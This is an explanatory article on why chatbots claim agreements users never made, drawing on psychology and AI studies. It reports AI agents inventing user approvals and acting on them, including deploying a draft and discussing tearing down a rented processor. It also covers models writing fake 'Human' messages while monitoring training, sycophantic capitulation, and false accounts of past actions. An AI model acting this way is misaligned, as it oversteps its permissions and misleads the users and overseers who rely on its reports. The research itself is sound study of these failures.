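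When a reply reveals a misunderstanding, people usually correct it in the next turn. Conversation analysts, following the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, call this third-position repair. In the van conversation, the chatbot's reply showed that it had treated the baker's "Perhaps, but" as a yes, so her next message was the usual place to correct it. But the reply also answered her question about insurance, which made a follow-up about insurance the more natural thing to write. If the chatbot had made its claim twenty messages later, the usual point for a correction would have passed, and she would first have had to find the remark it had misreported.

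All this describes conversations between people, where contradiction can also embarrass someone. A chatbot has no feelings to hurt in the ordinary sense, or at least most users don't act as if it does, and "I haven't decided that" takes two seconds to type. Some politeness does carry over, since Lachenmaier and colleagues cite research in which people used face-saving manners even with robots. Still, the third premise is weaker for chatbots than for people. Most of the baker's effort goes into noticing the claim and remembering what she wrote.

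### Do presuppositions persuade better than assertions?

The baker might also have accepted "Leasing is better" without a reason if the chatbot had simply asserted it. The argument applies specifically to claims of agreement only if people accept a point more readily when the speaker takes it for granted than when the speaker asserts it.

Thoma, Becker and Kißler (2023), in *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them*, tested this in three experiments in German. In the first, 124 people read 20 two-sentence advertisements for environmentally friendly products. The second sentence told them, for example, to replace plastic shampoo bottles with shampoo bars, and in half the cases it added "you too" (*auch du*), which presupposes that other people are already doing so. The first sentence either supported the presupposition by mentioning environmentally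 minded customers or mentioned only the product. Participants used seven-point scales to rate whether each advertisement motivated them to buy, was trustworthy, was relevant to them and could influence consumers. The researchers averaged the four ratings into a persuasiveness score.

The second experiment, with 83 people, used "again" (*wieder*) in advertisements for little-known medicines, such as iron capsules that "cover the daily need for iron again". The third used political statements about equal opportunities to compare verbs like "know", which present what follows as a fact, with verbs like "believe", which don't.

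The table gives the difference in persuasiveness between the two versions, in points on the seven-point scale. A positive number means the presupposition was more persuasive. The figures for "again" and for the verbs are calculated from the regression coefficients that Thoma and colleagues report.

| Wording | After a neutral sentence | After a supporting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "You too" | +0.23 | -0.09 |
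| "Again" | +0.35 | -0.27 |
| "Know" against "believe" | +0.59 | +0.05 |

Presuppositions had an advantage when the preceding text hadn't prepared for them, and little or none when it had. In the first two experiments, these opposite results nearly cancelled out, so presuppositions were no more persuasive overall. The advantages were also small. In the "you too" experiment, the gain of 0.23 points was roughly a sixth of the standard deviation of individual ratings, which was about 1.5 points. Thoma and colleagues expected the advantage of unprepared presuppositions to grow with readers' concern about the topic, but the effect didn't reach statistical significance in any of the three experiments.

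A false claim of agreement is always unprepared, and presuppositions did better in the unprepared condition. But the neutral sentences in the "you too" advertisements left open whether there were other customers, whereas the baker's own message counts against the chatbot's claim. The advertisements also made no claims about what the reader had said or decided. Besides carrying a presupposition, "you too" addresses the reader directly and suggests that other people are joining in. Those features can't fully explain the advantage, because the same words gave none after a supporting sentence, but they make the first experiment a less clean comparison than the one with the verbs.

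Researchers disagree about why a presupposition would persuade readers when the text hasn't prepared them for it. Thoma and colleagues describe the linguist Edoardo Lombardi Vallauri's hypothesis that readers examine presupposed content less critically because the writer presents it as already agreed. Marina Sbisà's older theory attributes the persuasion to accommodation, in which readers add the missing assumption to their own understanding. Reading times only partly support Lombardi Vallauri's hypothesis. People take longer to recognize a falsehood when a sentence presupposes it than when a sentence asserts it. But they also slow down at presuppositions the text hasn't prepared them for, by 7 to 8% at the critical word in two earlier German studies. Readers seem to notice that an assumption is missing and then often supply it themselves.

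### Models as hearers

Users also make false presuppositions, which the chatbot then has to object to. In their main experiment, Lachenmaier and colleagues tested this with questions that reversed the positions four German parties had declared for the 2024 European elections. In one question, they asked whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD did not favour permanent border controls within the EU. The AfD does favour them, so a good answer would correct the question. Llama 3 instead replied that there were signs that many voters had been angry.

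The researchers asked three models 882 such questions, three times each, and seven people sorted the answers by hand. The researchers also asked the models directly whether each party held each position, to check whether the models could identify the positions correctly.

| Model | Accepted the false presupposition | Unclear | Rejected it | Correct on direct questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 76.5% |
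| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% | 51.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% | 61.6% |

Lack of knowledge explains part of why models accept the false wording. But even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false version every time in only 53% of cases. The researchers suspect that the models also imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. GPT-4o was right on 89.5% of direct questions when the correct answer was yes and on only 63.6% when it was no. A 2025 companion study by Judith Sieker and colleagues examines, in the same political setting, how a model's susceptibility depends on the word that carries the presupposition and the kind of sentence around it.

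These models date from 2024, and two were small even then. The questions also concerned facts about the world, which a model may never have learned. By contrast, if a user falsely writes "since you agreed that leasing is better", a model with the full conversation in its input has the evidence to correct the claim. Its tendency to avoid contradicting users could still keep it from doing so.

A newer experiment, *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (Azin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested the more basic skill of recognizing what a sentence presupposes. It gave 90 sentences to 120 people and four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For "If Daniel drinks tea, he will make tea for his sister," the people and models rated how likely it was that Daniel had a sister, and the models also wrote out their reasoning. A judge model then graded that reasoning against a list of questions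 drawn from linguistic theory. The models whose ratings were closest to people's often gave incoherent reasons, while those that reasoned better gave less human-like ratings. The judge model was fallible, agreeing with two linguistics students on about 79% of the points they checked. The experiment didn't test whether a model would object to a false presupposition, but a model has to recognize a presupposition before it can reliably object to it.

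## Whether people and models notice a false report of what they said

The baker wrote her own messages, so she ought to be hard to mislead about them. Since 2005, psychologists have tested that expectation by falsely telling people that they made certain choices or held certain opinions, usually moments after they had indicated the opposite.

### Swapped faces

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. On some trials, the participant picked it up and explained the choice. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had turned down.

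Participants spotted 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Including those they mentioned in an interview afterwards raises the figure to at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Unlimited time to choose helped somewhat, but they still caught no more than 27% of swaps as they happened, even when the faces were dissimilar.

The researchers named this failure choice blindness. Participants defended choices they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they remembered something of their real choice even though they didn't object.

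### Reversed opinions

People may not care much which stranger's face they picked. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, ran a similar test with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email on a large scale now appeared to have agreed that they should.

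The experimenter then had participants read three answers aloud, two of them reversed, and restated each position to them ("so you do agree that..."). This restatement is the closest these experiments come to a chatbot's "since you agreed". Participants corrected 44% of the reversed moral principles and 50% of the reversed statements about current issues, including corrections they reported only afterwards. Overall, 69% of participants failed to correct at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants corrected reversals more often when they had stronger opinions on the statement, but even reversals of the most extreme ratings went uncorrected about a third of the time.

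Most participants who did object blamed themselves, with remarks such as "I must have misread". The same thing happened in an election survey by Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), reported in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, where only one person suspected that the researchers had changed her answers. If "we've established" doesn't match the baker's memory, she may likewise decide that she sounded keener on leasing than she meant to.

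The election survey also tested whether false answers affect a later decision. Before Sweden's 2010 election, the researchers moved an average of nearly seven of each participant's 12 answers towards the opposing coalition. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of participants accepted a total that conflicted with their earlier position. Their voting intentions moved towards that total by an average of 16 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with less than 2 millimetres in a group with unaltered answers.

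That effect may not be general. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues ran a similar test in Argentina (*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, 2017) and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were less confident about altered answers than about genuine ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some people may sense that something is wrong without being able to say what.

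*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) examined how long the changes in attitude last. In the first experiment, 140 people rated political proposals on a tablet, which then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, and the other half also had to explain it. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they rated the same proposals again, later in the session and about a week afterwards, both groups' attitudes had shifted, but the shift was considerably larger among those who had explained their answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. People with better analytical skills corrected more alterations, but politically involved people did not.

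Having to give reasons may explain why the change lasted. Strandberg and colleagues contrast their result with a study of faces by Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, which found a shift in people's preferences at first but not a week later. If giving reasons matters, a chatbot that asks the baker "What made you settle on leasing?" could influence her more than one that only tells her she settled on it.

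### Swapped chatbot answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the swap with AI-written text to test how reliably people judge which of two answers is better, since companies train chatbots partly on such judgments. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. After four of the choices, the page showed the answer they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify it. Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 workers missed all four.

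One worker had picked an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. After the swap, the worker praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer itself a planet, for giving "specific and accurate information". Of all the justifications, 21% were based on the substituted answer, 35.5% were too vague to match to either answer, and 34.5% fitted the worker's original choice. In those last cases, workers seem to have written from memory, perhaps without reading the page closely. Nine workers who hadn't objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

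The 91% therefore includes people who noticed, or partly noticed, and didn't say so. That matters for a theory of self-knowledge, but less for the baker, whose silence has the same effect whatever the reason.

Unnoticed errors of this kind can also be hard to find later. Wu also deliberately swapped labels in data used to train two models that score answers. For the smaller model, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers. But swapping 20% lowered its accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 2.5 percentage points.

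| Study | What the false report was about | How people received it | Noticed or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, 2005 | The face they preferred | A photograph of the other face | 13% at once, at most 26% in all |
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Their moral views | Reversed statements beside their own ratings | 44% of principles, 50% of current issues |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Their views on election issues | An altered answer sheet | 22% |
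| Strandberg and colleagues, 2018 | Their views on political proposals | Ratings moved on a tablet | About half |
| Wu, 2026 | The chatbot answer they preferred | The other answer, labeled as their choice | 9% |

Detection depends on the task. Participants in *Self-delivered misinformation* corrected 61% of 161 altered answers, while those in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* detected 40.5% of 264.

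These rates can't be applied directly to "as we've established", because in every experiment in the table the researchers falsified the evidence itself. A participant who checked the photograph or the answer sheet found support for the false report. The chatbot leaves the baker's message unchanged, so she can catch the error more easily than any of the participants if she scrolls up to check. But she has less reason to check. Participants had the false report in front of them and often had to explain it, whereas the chatbot mentions the agreement in passing before it lists insurance policies. She may accommodate the claim to get to the list.

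The participants had also taken a position, which the researchers then reversed. The baker's "Perhaps, but" was closer to no position. The moral survey can't show what happens to undecided people, because the researchers left out neutral answers, which stay neutral when a statement is reversed. But if people with stronger opinions correct false reports more often, a half-formed view like hers is probably easier to replace.

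### Models told they preferred the other answer

Users can misreport a chatbot's words too. Wu tested this with 15 models from eight developers. Each model read two answers, chose one and gave its reasons. Wu then told the model it had chosen the other answer ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Across 200 pairs of answers, nine models accepted the false report at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 first called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". After being told it had preferred A, it called the same response "focused, clear, and relevant".

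Most of the models did far better than the online workers, but the models had an easier task because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the input when they replied. The workers could no longer see the two answers side by side.

Wu then had the models give only their choice in the first turn, without reasons. Four of the 15 became significantly more likely to accept the false report, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false report, and one did better than before. The model's choice was still in the input and still contradicted the user's claim, but some models seem to object only when several sentences contradict the false report.

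Wu concludes that these models match text instead of monitoring their own choices. Matching text is the right way to check a claim of agreement, because the record is text. The more worrying finding is that matching can easily fail when there is little text to match, as with the baker, whose whole position on leasing was one short sentence.

Models also accepted the false report more often when their first preference was "weak", which Wu defined as differing from the original human annotators' choice. This definition doesn't directly measure how sure the model was.

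In another condition, the user reported the model's choice correctly but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. The figure leaves out two other models because a coding error had combined the false report with the pressure to reconsider.

That condition contained no false report. The models had a correct account of their choice, but they abandoned the choice because the user disagreed, even though the user gave no argument. A model can therefore be good at noticing a misreport and still be poor at holding its position. The calm condition separates these two abilities less clearly, because a model might notice the mismatch and go along with it anyway. Deferring to the user's taste may also be reasonable when two answers are almost equally good. A model that openly changes its mind misreports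 something only if it then claims that it preferred the other answer all along.

The 15 models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, are all now old, and several were their developers' smaller, cheaper models even when new. The results are therefore better evidence that models differ widely than evidence of how a current chatbot would behave. The test was also simple, because the false report named the wrong one of two labeled options. A change of meaning in ordinary prose may be harder to catch, as it was for the models in Bensen's sessions.

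### Invented shared memories

Some false reports concern earlier conversations, which a chatbot may have access to only through stored notes. For *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to plausible but invented memories. The baker, for example, might ask, "Since I told you last month that I'd ruled out diesel, which vans should I look at?" when she had never mentioned diesel. A judge model scored each reply from 0 (completely accepted the invented memory) to 1 (completely resisted it).

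The researchers tested each model without memory and then with four systems that store and retrieve information about the user. The table shows average scores, multiplied by 100, for four of the models.

| Model | No memory | With a memory system |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5 | 22.2 to 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.4 | 14.0 to 17.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.8 | 16.7 to 26.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 18.5 to 25.8 |

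All four models were worse at resisting invented memories when they had real ones to check against. Hu and colleagues found that models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question across their tests, after adjusting for length. The memory systems also returned notes even when they held nothing relevant. A model that searches for notes on the baker's diesel decision and gets a few real remarks about vans may take them as confirmation.

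A simpler explanation for part of the drop may be that a model with no memory can reject any reference to a past conversation by replying that it can't see one, without checking anything. But three of the four models scored below 40 even without memory, so they often failed to do that. These models, too, date from 2025 or earlier.

### When users do object

Some users object readily, at least when they know the chatbot has its facts wrong. For the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister* (Radboud University, 2025), Erdal searched WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Erdal found 24 exchanges in which a user recognized an error and kept pursuing it over several messages, and analysed six in detail.

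The users objected in four main ways. Some contradicted the chatbot, gently ("isn't it 8758 not 11195?", about an asteroid's number) or in capital letters. Some tested it with questions whose answers they already knew. Others suggested an explanation for the error and asked the chatbot to confirm it ("did you hallucinate?"). And some complained, including the user whose words gave the thesis its title.

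When corrected, the chatbot usually apologized and told the user they were right, but it often repeated the mistake or made a new one. One user asked about Nancy B., a patient who won a Canadian court case for the right to refuse treatment. The chatbot said she was in a vegetative state while her family fought over her care. "No she chose to withdraw care herself," the user wrote. The chatbot began its reply with "You are correct that" and then described her as in a coma and "unable to make her own medical decisions".

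That reply is a real example of a chatbot misreporting a user's position. It credits the user with the opposite of what they had just written, in the same sentence that accepts their correction. The user then pasted 175 words from an authoritative source, and the chatbot paraphrased them accurately. But in its next paragraph on the Nancy B. case, it wrote that her parents had disagreed with her decision, although the pasted text said that her family had come to accept it.

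Chatbots also gave false accounts of their own past actions. After supplying three dead links to a laptop support page, one said that the link might have changed "since I last checked", though it had never checked. When another user asked whether a series of broken links led to "fake websites you made", the chatbot confessed to misleading the user. The confession is weak evidence, because the user's opening instructions had told the chatbot to make up answers it didn't know. But it resembles Wu's experiment, in which some models adopted a user's account of what the models had done.

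Erdal's search can't show how often users object or how often a correction works. It selected only conversations in which the trouble continued after the first objection, so it left out errors that users missed and errors that the chatbot fixed straight away. The errors also mostly concerned outside facts that the users already knew, and the models are long out of date. Even so, the Nancy B. exchange suggests that if the baker writes, "No, we haven't established that," she should check whether the next list still contains only policies for leased vans, because an apology wouldn't show that the chatbot had dropped the premise.

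## How a model comes to claim an agreement that never happened

The baker had written "Perhaps, but I'd want to see the five-year costs first" a few lines before the chatbot wrote "Since we've established that leasing is the better choice", and her words were still in its input. In a long session, a summary might have replaced them with wrong ones, but here the model had her actual words and still misreported them. Nobody seems to have traced such a claim to its cause in a real conversation. Some proposed causes are guesses about writing style, but users have seen at least one, confusion about who is speaking, in their own conversations.

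### A habit of phrasing

Language models learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. Much of the explanatory prose in that text comes from proofs, lectures and essays, where "we" is often only a courtesy to the reader, as in a mathematician's "as we have shown". A model could learn to use such a phrase to connect paragraphs, then use it in a chat, where "we" includes a real person who may disagree.

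This explanation is plausible but still a conjecture. Researchers could test it by having users accept a point in some conversations and leave it open in others, then counting how often the model calls the point established. If the phrase is only a connective, the user's acceptance should make little difference. The explanation also covers only some of the wording. Lecturers often say "we've established" but rarely say "the three-year term you asked for", so claims that single out the user probably have another cause.

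Chance may also play a part. At each step a model scores the possible next words, and the software usually picks one of the more likely ones at random. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gave two models factual records, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked questions such as whether the log recorded more than five. Even when a model scored the true answer higher, the random draw sometimes picked the false one. The usual settings left the false answer possible in only 123 of 480 cases for one model and 31 of 480 for the other. In those cases, about one answer in five was false.

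The chatbot may have written "established" even though "discussed" was more likely. Each new word becomes part of the input for the next, so a list of lease policies naturally follows "Since we've established that leasing is the better choice". If so, one unlikely word could lead to the whole reply, although Shkolnikov tested yes-or-no answers, not phrases like this.

### Losing track of who spoke

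The best-documented cases come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which a model edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes how Dwyer asked it to preview an article he was writing and list the five worst errors. It found five real typos. It then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft with the typos. When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

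The sentence about the typos was in the conversation, but the model had written it and wrongly attributed the agreement to the user. It repeated the claim when the user questioned it. Dwyer had switched off the prompts that ask for permission before the tool acts, so nothing stopped the model from carrying out its own instruction. The harm was small because the model corrected the typos and republished the article.

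In Dwyer's other example, Claude Code failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether to run it again for the missing routes. It then answered its own question in the user's voice, saying "That's enough, thanks!" and, about the remaining routes, "I'll check Skyscanner manually."

*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) added two cases from other people in April. In one, Claude wrote an instruction to shut down an expensive rented processor ("Tear down the H100 too") and then said the instruction came from the user. In the other, it asked whether to save the changes to the project's history ("Shall I commit this progress?") and treated its own question as the user's approval.

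*Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes similar behaviour when the tool was left alone to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it wrote itself messages headed "Human", sometimes with instructions to monitor differently, and then followed them. The writer and a colleague saw this with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A commenter reported a case from late March in which the model asked whether to commit some work. After a notice that a background task had finished, the next line read "Yes, please commit", followed by an instruction to change a default setting. The commenter stopped it and wrote, "I didn't type that." This time the model accepted the correction and said it would disregard the message.

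### Software or model

A model can write the user's lines because it learned from text that contains both sides of conversations. Developers then train it to write only its own side and end its turn with a marker, where the software stops it and waits for the user. The model may still write something that sounds like the user within its own turn and later attribute it to the user, even though the text is correctly labeled as the model's. The software may also put text that the user never typed under the user's label. If the model then says "that was your message", the claim is false but matches the input the model received.

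Dwyer blamed the software at first because the model seemed so confident. After his April article reached the top of the discussion site Hacker News, he added that several people doubted this explanation, since users had reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. In May, a user of Cursor, a code editor from another company, posted *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* on its forum. Messages the user hadn't sent, including one in Chinese that means "I choose B", had appeared as user input, and the model had responded to them. Cursor was running Claude Opus 4.7, so a bug found only in Claude Code can't explain that case. But another stray message, an instruction to continue after the last response was interrupted, reads more like an automatic message from the editor than something a model made up.

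Software also sometimes mislabels messages. In June 2026 Anthropic fixed a fault that made Claude Code treat messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input. After the fix, those messages could no longer approve a pending action in the tool's automatic mode. Even when the software works as designed, it labels many messages as the user's that no user wrote. *F 002 claude user role is not human* (2026), an analysis of a stored Claude Code history, estimates that 86.7% of the entries labelled as the user's were not plausibly typed by a person. Most were tool results or text that Claude Code had inserted. The label is therefore a poor sign that a person wrote the message.

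The "Yes, please commit" case suggests that the error came from the model. In the commenter's transcript, that line begins with the bullet that Claude Code puts before the model's output, while "I didn't type that" begins with the arrow it puts before typed messages. The software therefore attributed the line correctly, at least on screen, but the screen doesn't show exactly what text the model received.

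Commenters on LessWrong also wondered whether the model invents messages that suit it. If an imaginary user lets the model skip a test, the model can skip it and still be following instructions. The known cases fit this idea fairly well, since the invented users told the model to publish, to stop searching or to save its work. But harmless invented messages would probably go unreported, because people are much more likely to notice and post about one that leads to an action.

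Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied to Dwyer directly. In the nearest thing to a reply, a July 2026 release note, it said that Claude Code's notices about background tasks now make clear that nobody has typed anything, so that the tool won't act on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This closely matches the "Yes, please commit" case, where such a notice came just before the false approval. According to *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), an outside review of the release notes, messages passed between sessions also stopped carrying the user's permission in the same period. These changes limit what a false approval can do, but they don't explain why the model wrote one.

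### How models mark their own messages

If the model can misread a correctly labelled conversation, the fault should be visible inside the model. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for it in 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. They placed short neutral passages in a conversation, presenting each one as the model's own message, as the user's and as the system's, and changed only the label and its formatting. They then compared the model's internal representations of the passage, which are long lists of numbers computed at each layer, and asked the model who had written the message.

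All 25 models received labels showing who wrote each message, but only 13 had internal representations that set their own message apart from the other two. Only seven of those 13 could also recognise the message as their own when asked, and none of the other 12 could, so most models couldn't reliably use the labels to pick out their own messages. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the seven, answered "you" with a probability of 77% for its own messages and at most 7% for the others.

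The researchers then edited the mark in six of the models, replacing the few numbers that distinguished the model's own message with the values for the same text from a user. The models almost entirely stopped claiming the message as their own, though they could still report the last number in the message and do unrelated multiplication. The opposite edit made models claim the user's messages as their own, weakly in some models and strongly in others.

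Another test is closer to Dwyer's cases because the model is never asked who wrote anything. In a number-guessing game, the writer of one message says they have picked the secret number. The model should reply "Go ahead" if it wrote that message, and guess if the user did. In the models that could play the game properly, editing the mark shifted which role they took. A model that loses the mark can therefore act on a wrong idea of who said what without stating it.

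The dispute over software or model may not have a single answer, because how the software formats a conversation can affect whether the label works. Qwen3.8-27B's usual format adds an empty space for reasoning to the model's earlier messages. When Li and colleagues left out that space but kept the message and label the same, the probability that the model recognised its own message fell from 79% to 10%, or to 63% if it reasoned before answering.

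Claude was not among the models tested, and passages of about 60 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) are much simpler than an hour of programming. When role labels are weak, a model might rely on how a passage sounds. In another experiment, reported in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that this affects models' internal sense of who is speaking more than the role label does. A model might therefore attribute "That's enough, thanks!" to the user because it sounds like something a user would say, even if the user didn't write it.

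### Conclusions the user never saw

Many models write private reasoning before they reply. Suppose the van chatbot had compared rough costs in its reasoning, concluded that leasing was better, and then told the baker only that leasing "may suit" her. If that reasoning was still in its input when it wrote the next reply, it could be referring to a comparison it had actually made. It would still be wrong to say "we", because the baker never saw the comparison.

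Whether a model still has access to its earlier reasoning depends on the product. *Many reasoning models lose access to their CoT between turns*, another LessWrong post, collects the developers' documentation on this. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the written reasoning.) According to its documentation, OpenAI keeps the inputs and outputs of each step and discards the reasoning. Anthropic's API, the service through which developers use its models, removes earlier reasoning for older models and keeps it by default from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards. Models generally keep their reasoning during a series of tool calls and lose it when the user sends a new message.

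If the software deletes the model's reasoning, the model has the conclusion it told the user but not the argument behind it, and might assume that the argument had been part of the conversation. A bug at Anthropic created similar conditions. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that from March 26 to April 10, 2026, the bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for more than an hour. Claude went on working "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its actions. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention false claims about what users had said.

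The dates also rule the bug out as a general explanation for the confusion about speakers. Dwyer saw his cases in January, before the bug existed, and Anthropic had fixed it before releasing Opus 4.7, which also invented user messages. The "Yes, please commit" case falls within those two weeks, but the report doesn't show that the session had been idle. Reasoning can still disappear in smaller ways. In November 2026 Anthropic noted that Claude Code may drop earlier reasoning when a user resumes a conversation started on certain older versions.

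Users can also assume that a model has seen something it hasn't. Language Log's *Conversational common ground* (2026) describes a user whose Claude app displayed a note that the model Fable 5 was unavailable. The user asked when that would change, and Claude answered about a video game called Fable. One commenter suspected that the model had never received the note. If so, the user treated the note as shared because it was on the screen, just as a model might treat its private reasoning as shared because it is in the input.

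All this shows that the user and the model can be working from different texts, but not that the difference causes false claims of agreement. Someone could test whether it does by running the same conversations with the reasoning kept, deleted or shown to the user, and counting the false claims in each version.

### Reports of earlier decisions

If the baker asked what it meant by "established", the chatbot might answer that it had already settled on leasing when it first replied. Shkolnikov's experiment with secret choices shows why that answer proves little. He gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Later he asked which they had chosen.

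Every run contained exactly the same text up to that question. A model's state depends entirely on the text it has processed, so every run was also in the same state, and none could contain a choice that another lacked. Yet the answers were spread across all ten options. The differences must have arisen when the models answered, even though each answer was presented as a report of an earlier choice. Answers also changed when the same run was asked again at different points.

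The models reliably used choices that were in the text. When the input stated that the secret choice was number 8, they assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. When Shkolnikov had a model pick an option at random and added the pick to the conversation, the model's later answers matched it about 99% of the time. Its explanations matched the pick too, so it could give reasons for a choice it had made at random.

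The argument holds only if the model does no private reasoning before "DONE". If the model writes "I'll take 7" in its reasoning and that reasoning stays in its input, it has made a choice and can report it accurately. One LessWrong commenter tested something similar by having a Claude Opus model write a story in its reasoning and describe the story in the next turn. The commenter recalled that the description stayed much the same when only the last turn was regenerated but changed when both turns were, which suggests the model could still read its story. The post's writer, however, found that Opus 4.8 in Claude Code said it couldn't retrieve the solution to a problem it had solved in its reasoning. Both checks were informal, and the two products may handle reasoning differently.

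### Filling gaps about the user

A model may also guess what the user wants and then treat the guess as something the user said. If the baker mentions that her shop is new, the chatbot may infer that she has little cash. "You probably want low upfront costs" would be a reasonable guess. But if the chatbot says "Since you want to keep upfront costs down", it presents the guess as a preference she stated, and if it says "since you've decided against buying", it presents the guess as a decision she made.

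Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, measured how readily models make the first of these moves. Their test, MirageBench, has 150 invented users. For each user, a model receives three facts and performs six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile or describing the user's apartment. In the paper's example, the model learns that a user is a software engineer, went rock climbing and has a cat that spilled the coffee. It infers that the user is probably single, likes indie rock and lives in a minimalist apartment.

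A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted every claim about the users into four classes. "Grounded" claims restated the facts, and "reasonable" claims added one common-sense inference. "Stereotype" claims relied on assumptions about people in a certain job or group, and "fabricated" claims had no basis at all. The last two classes counted as going beyond the evidence. A person who classified 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers agreed with it 95% of the time on whether a claim went beyond the evidence.

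The 12 models made 143,616 claims, and on average 41.6% of a model's claims went beyond the evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, at 35.1%, and Qwen3-8B had the highest, at 48.7%. Fabrications were about three times as common as stereotypes. Rates varied by task, from 27% for choosing a gift to 59% for describing the apartment.

Those figures overstate how often a model would make things up about the baker. The judge counted inventions even when the task required them, and nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts without inventing most of it. A user who asks for a dating profile may well expect guesses in the first draft. MirageBench also tested claims about what users are like, not about what they had agreed to. It shows that models readily state guesses about people as facts, but whether they then describe those guesses as the user's own decisions is still unmeasured.

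Sun and colleagues also had each model check its own claims. Qwen3-8B flagged only 13% of its claims as going too far, while the judge flagged 48.7%. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them. The rank correlation was -0.60, but with so few models its confidence interval runs from -0.90 to just above zero. Within a single model, the self-check helped somewhat in separating better-supported claims from worse ones. But a model that reports fewer guesses about its users than other models do isn't necessarily making fewer.

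In a small pilot, models kept profiles of two invented users over eight rounds of conversation. Most models added between 5 and 15 inferences per round, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5%. The models had been told to preserve what was already in the profile, which partly explains why they removed so few.

### How often it happens

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often phrases such as "as we've established" are false in real chat logs. Someone could make one from a public collection such as WildChat, the million or so conversations that Erdal searched for user corrections. They could search for "as we agreed", "since you decided" and similar phrases, then check each result against the earlier messages. The search would miss claims with no such phrase, like "the lease you chose", and WildChat's models are too old to represent current ones.

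An older study, *Am I Me or You?* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2021), measured confusion between speakers in a chatbot that played characters in a fantasy game. Human judges found that the chatbot mistook its own identity in about 6.5% of its messages, which affected 35% of conversations. For example, a model playing a kitchen helper told a hunter, "I'm just a poor hunter trying to make a living." The judges found the same fault in 1.3% of lines written by people. The chatbot could read only the last 128 tokens, but missing text was not the main problem. When the limit was extended to 1,024 tokens, enough for the whole conversation, the rate was slightly higher, at 7.4%.

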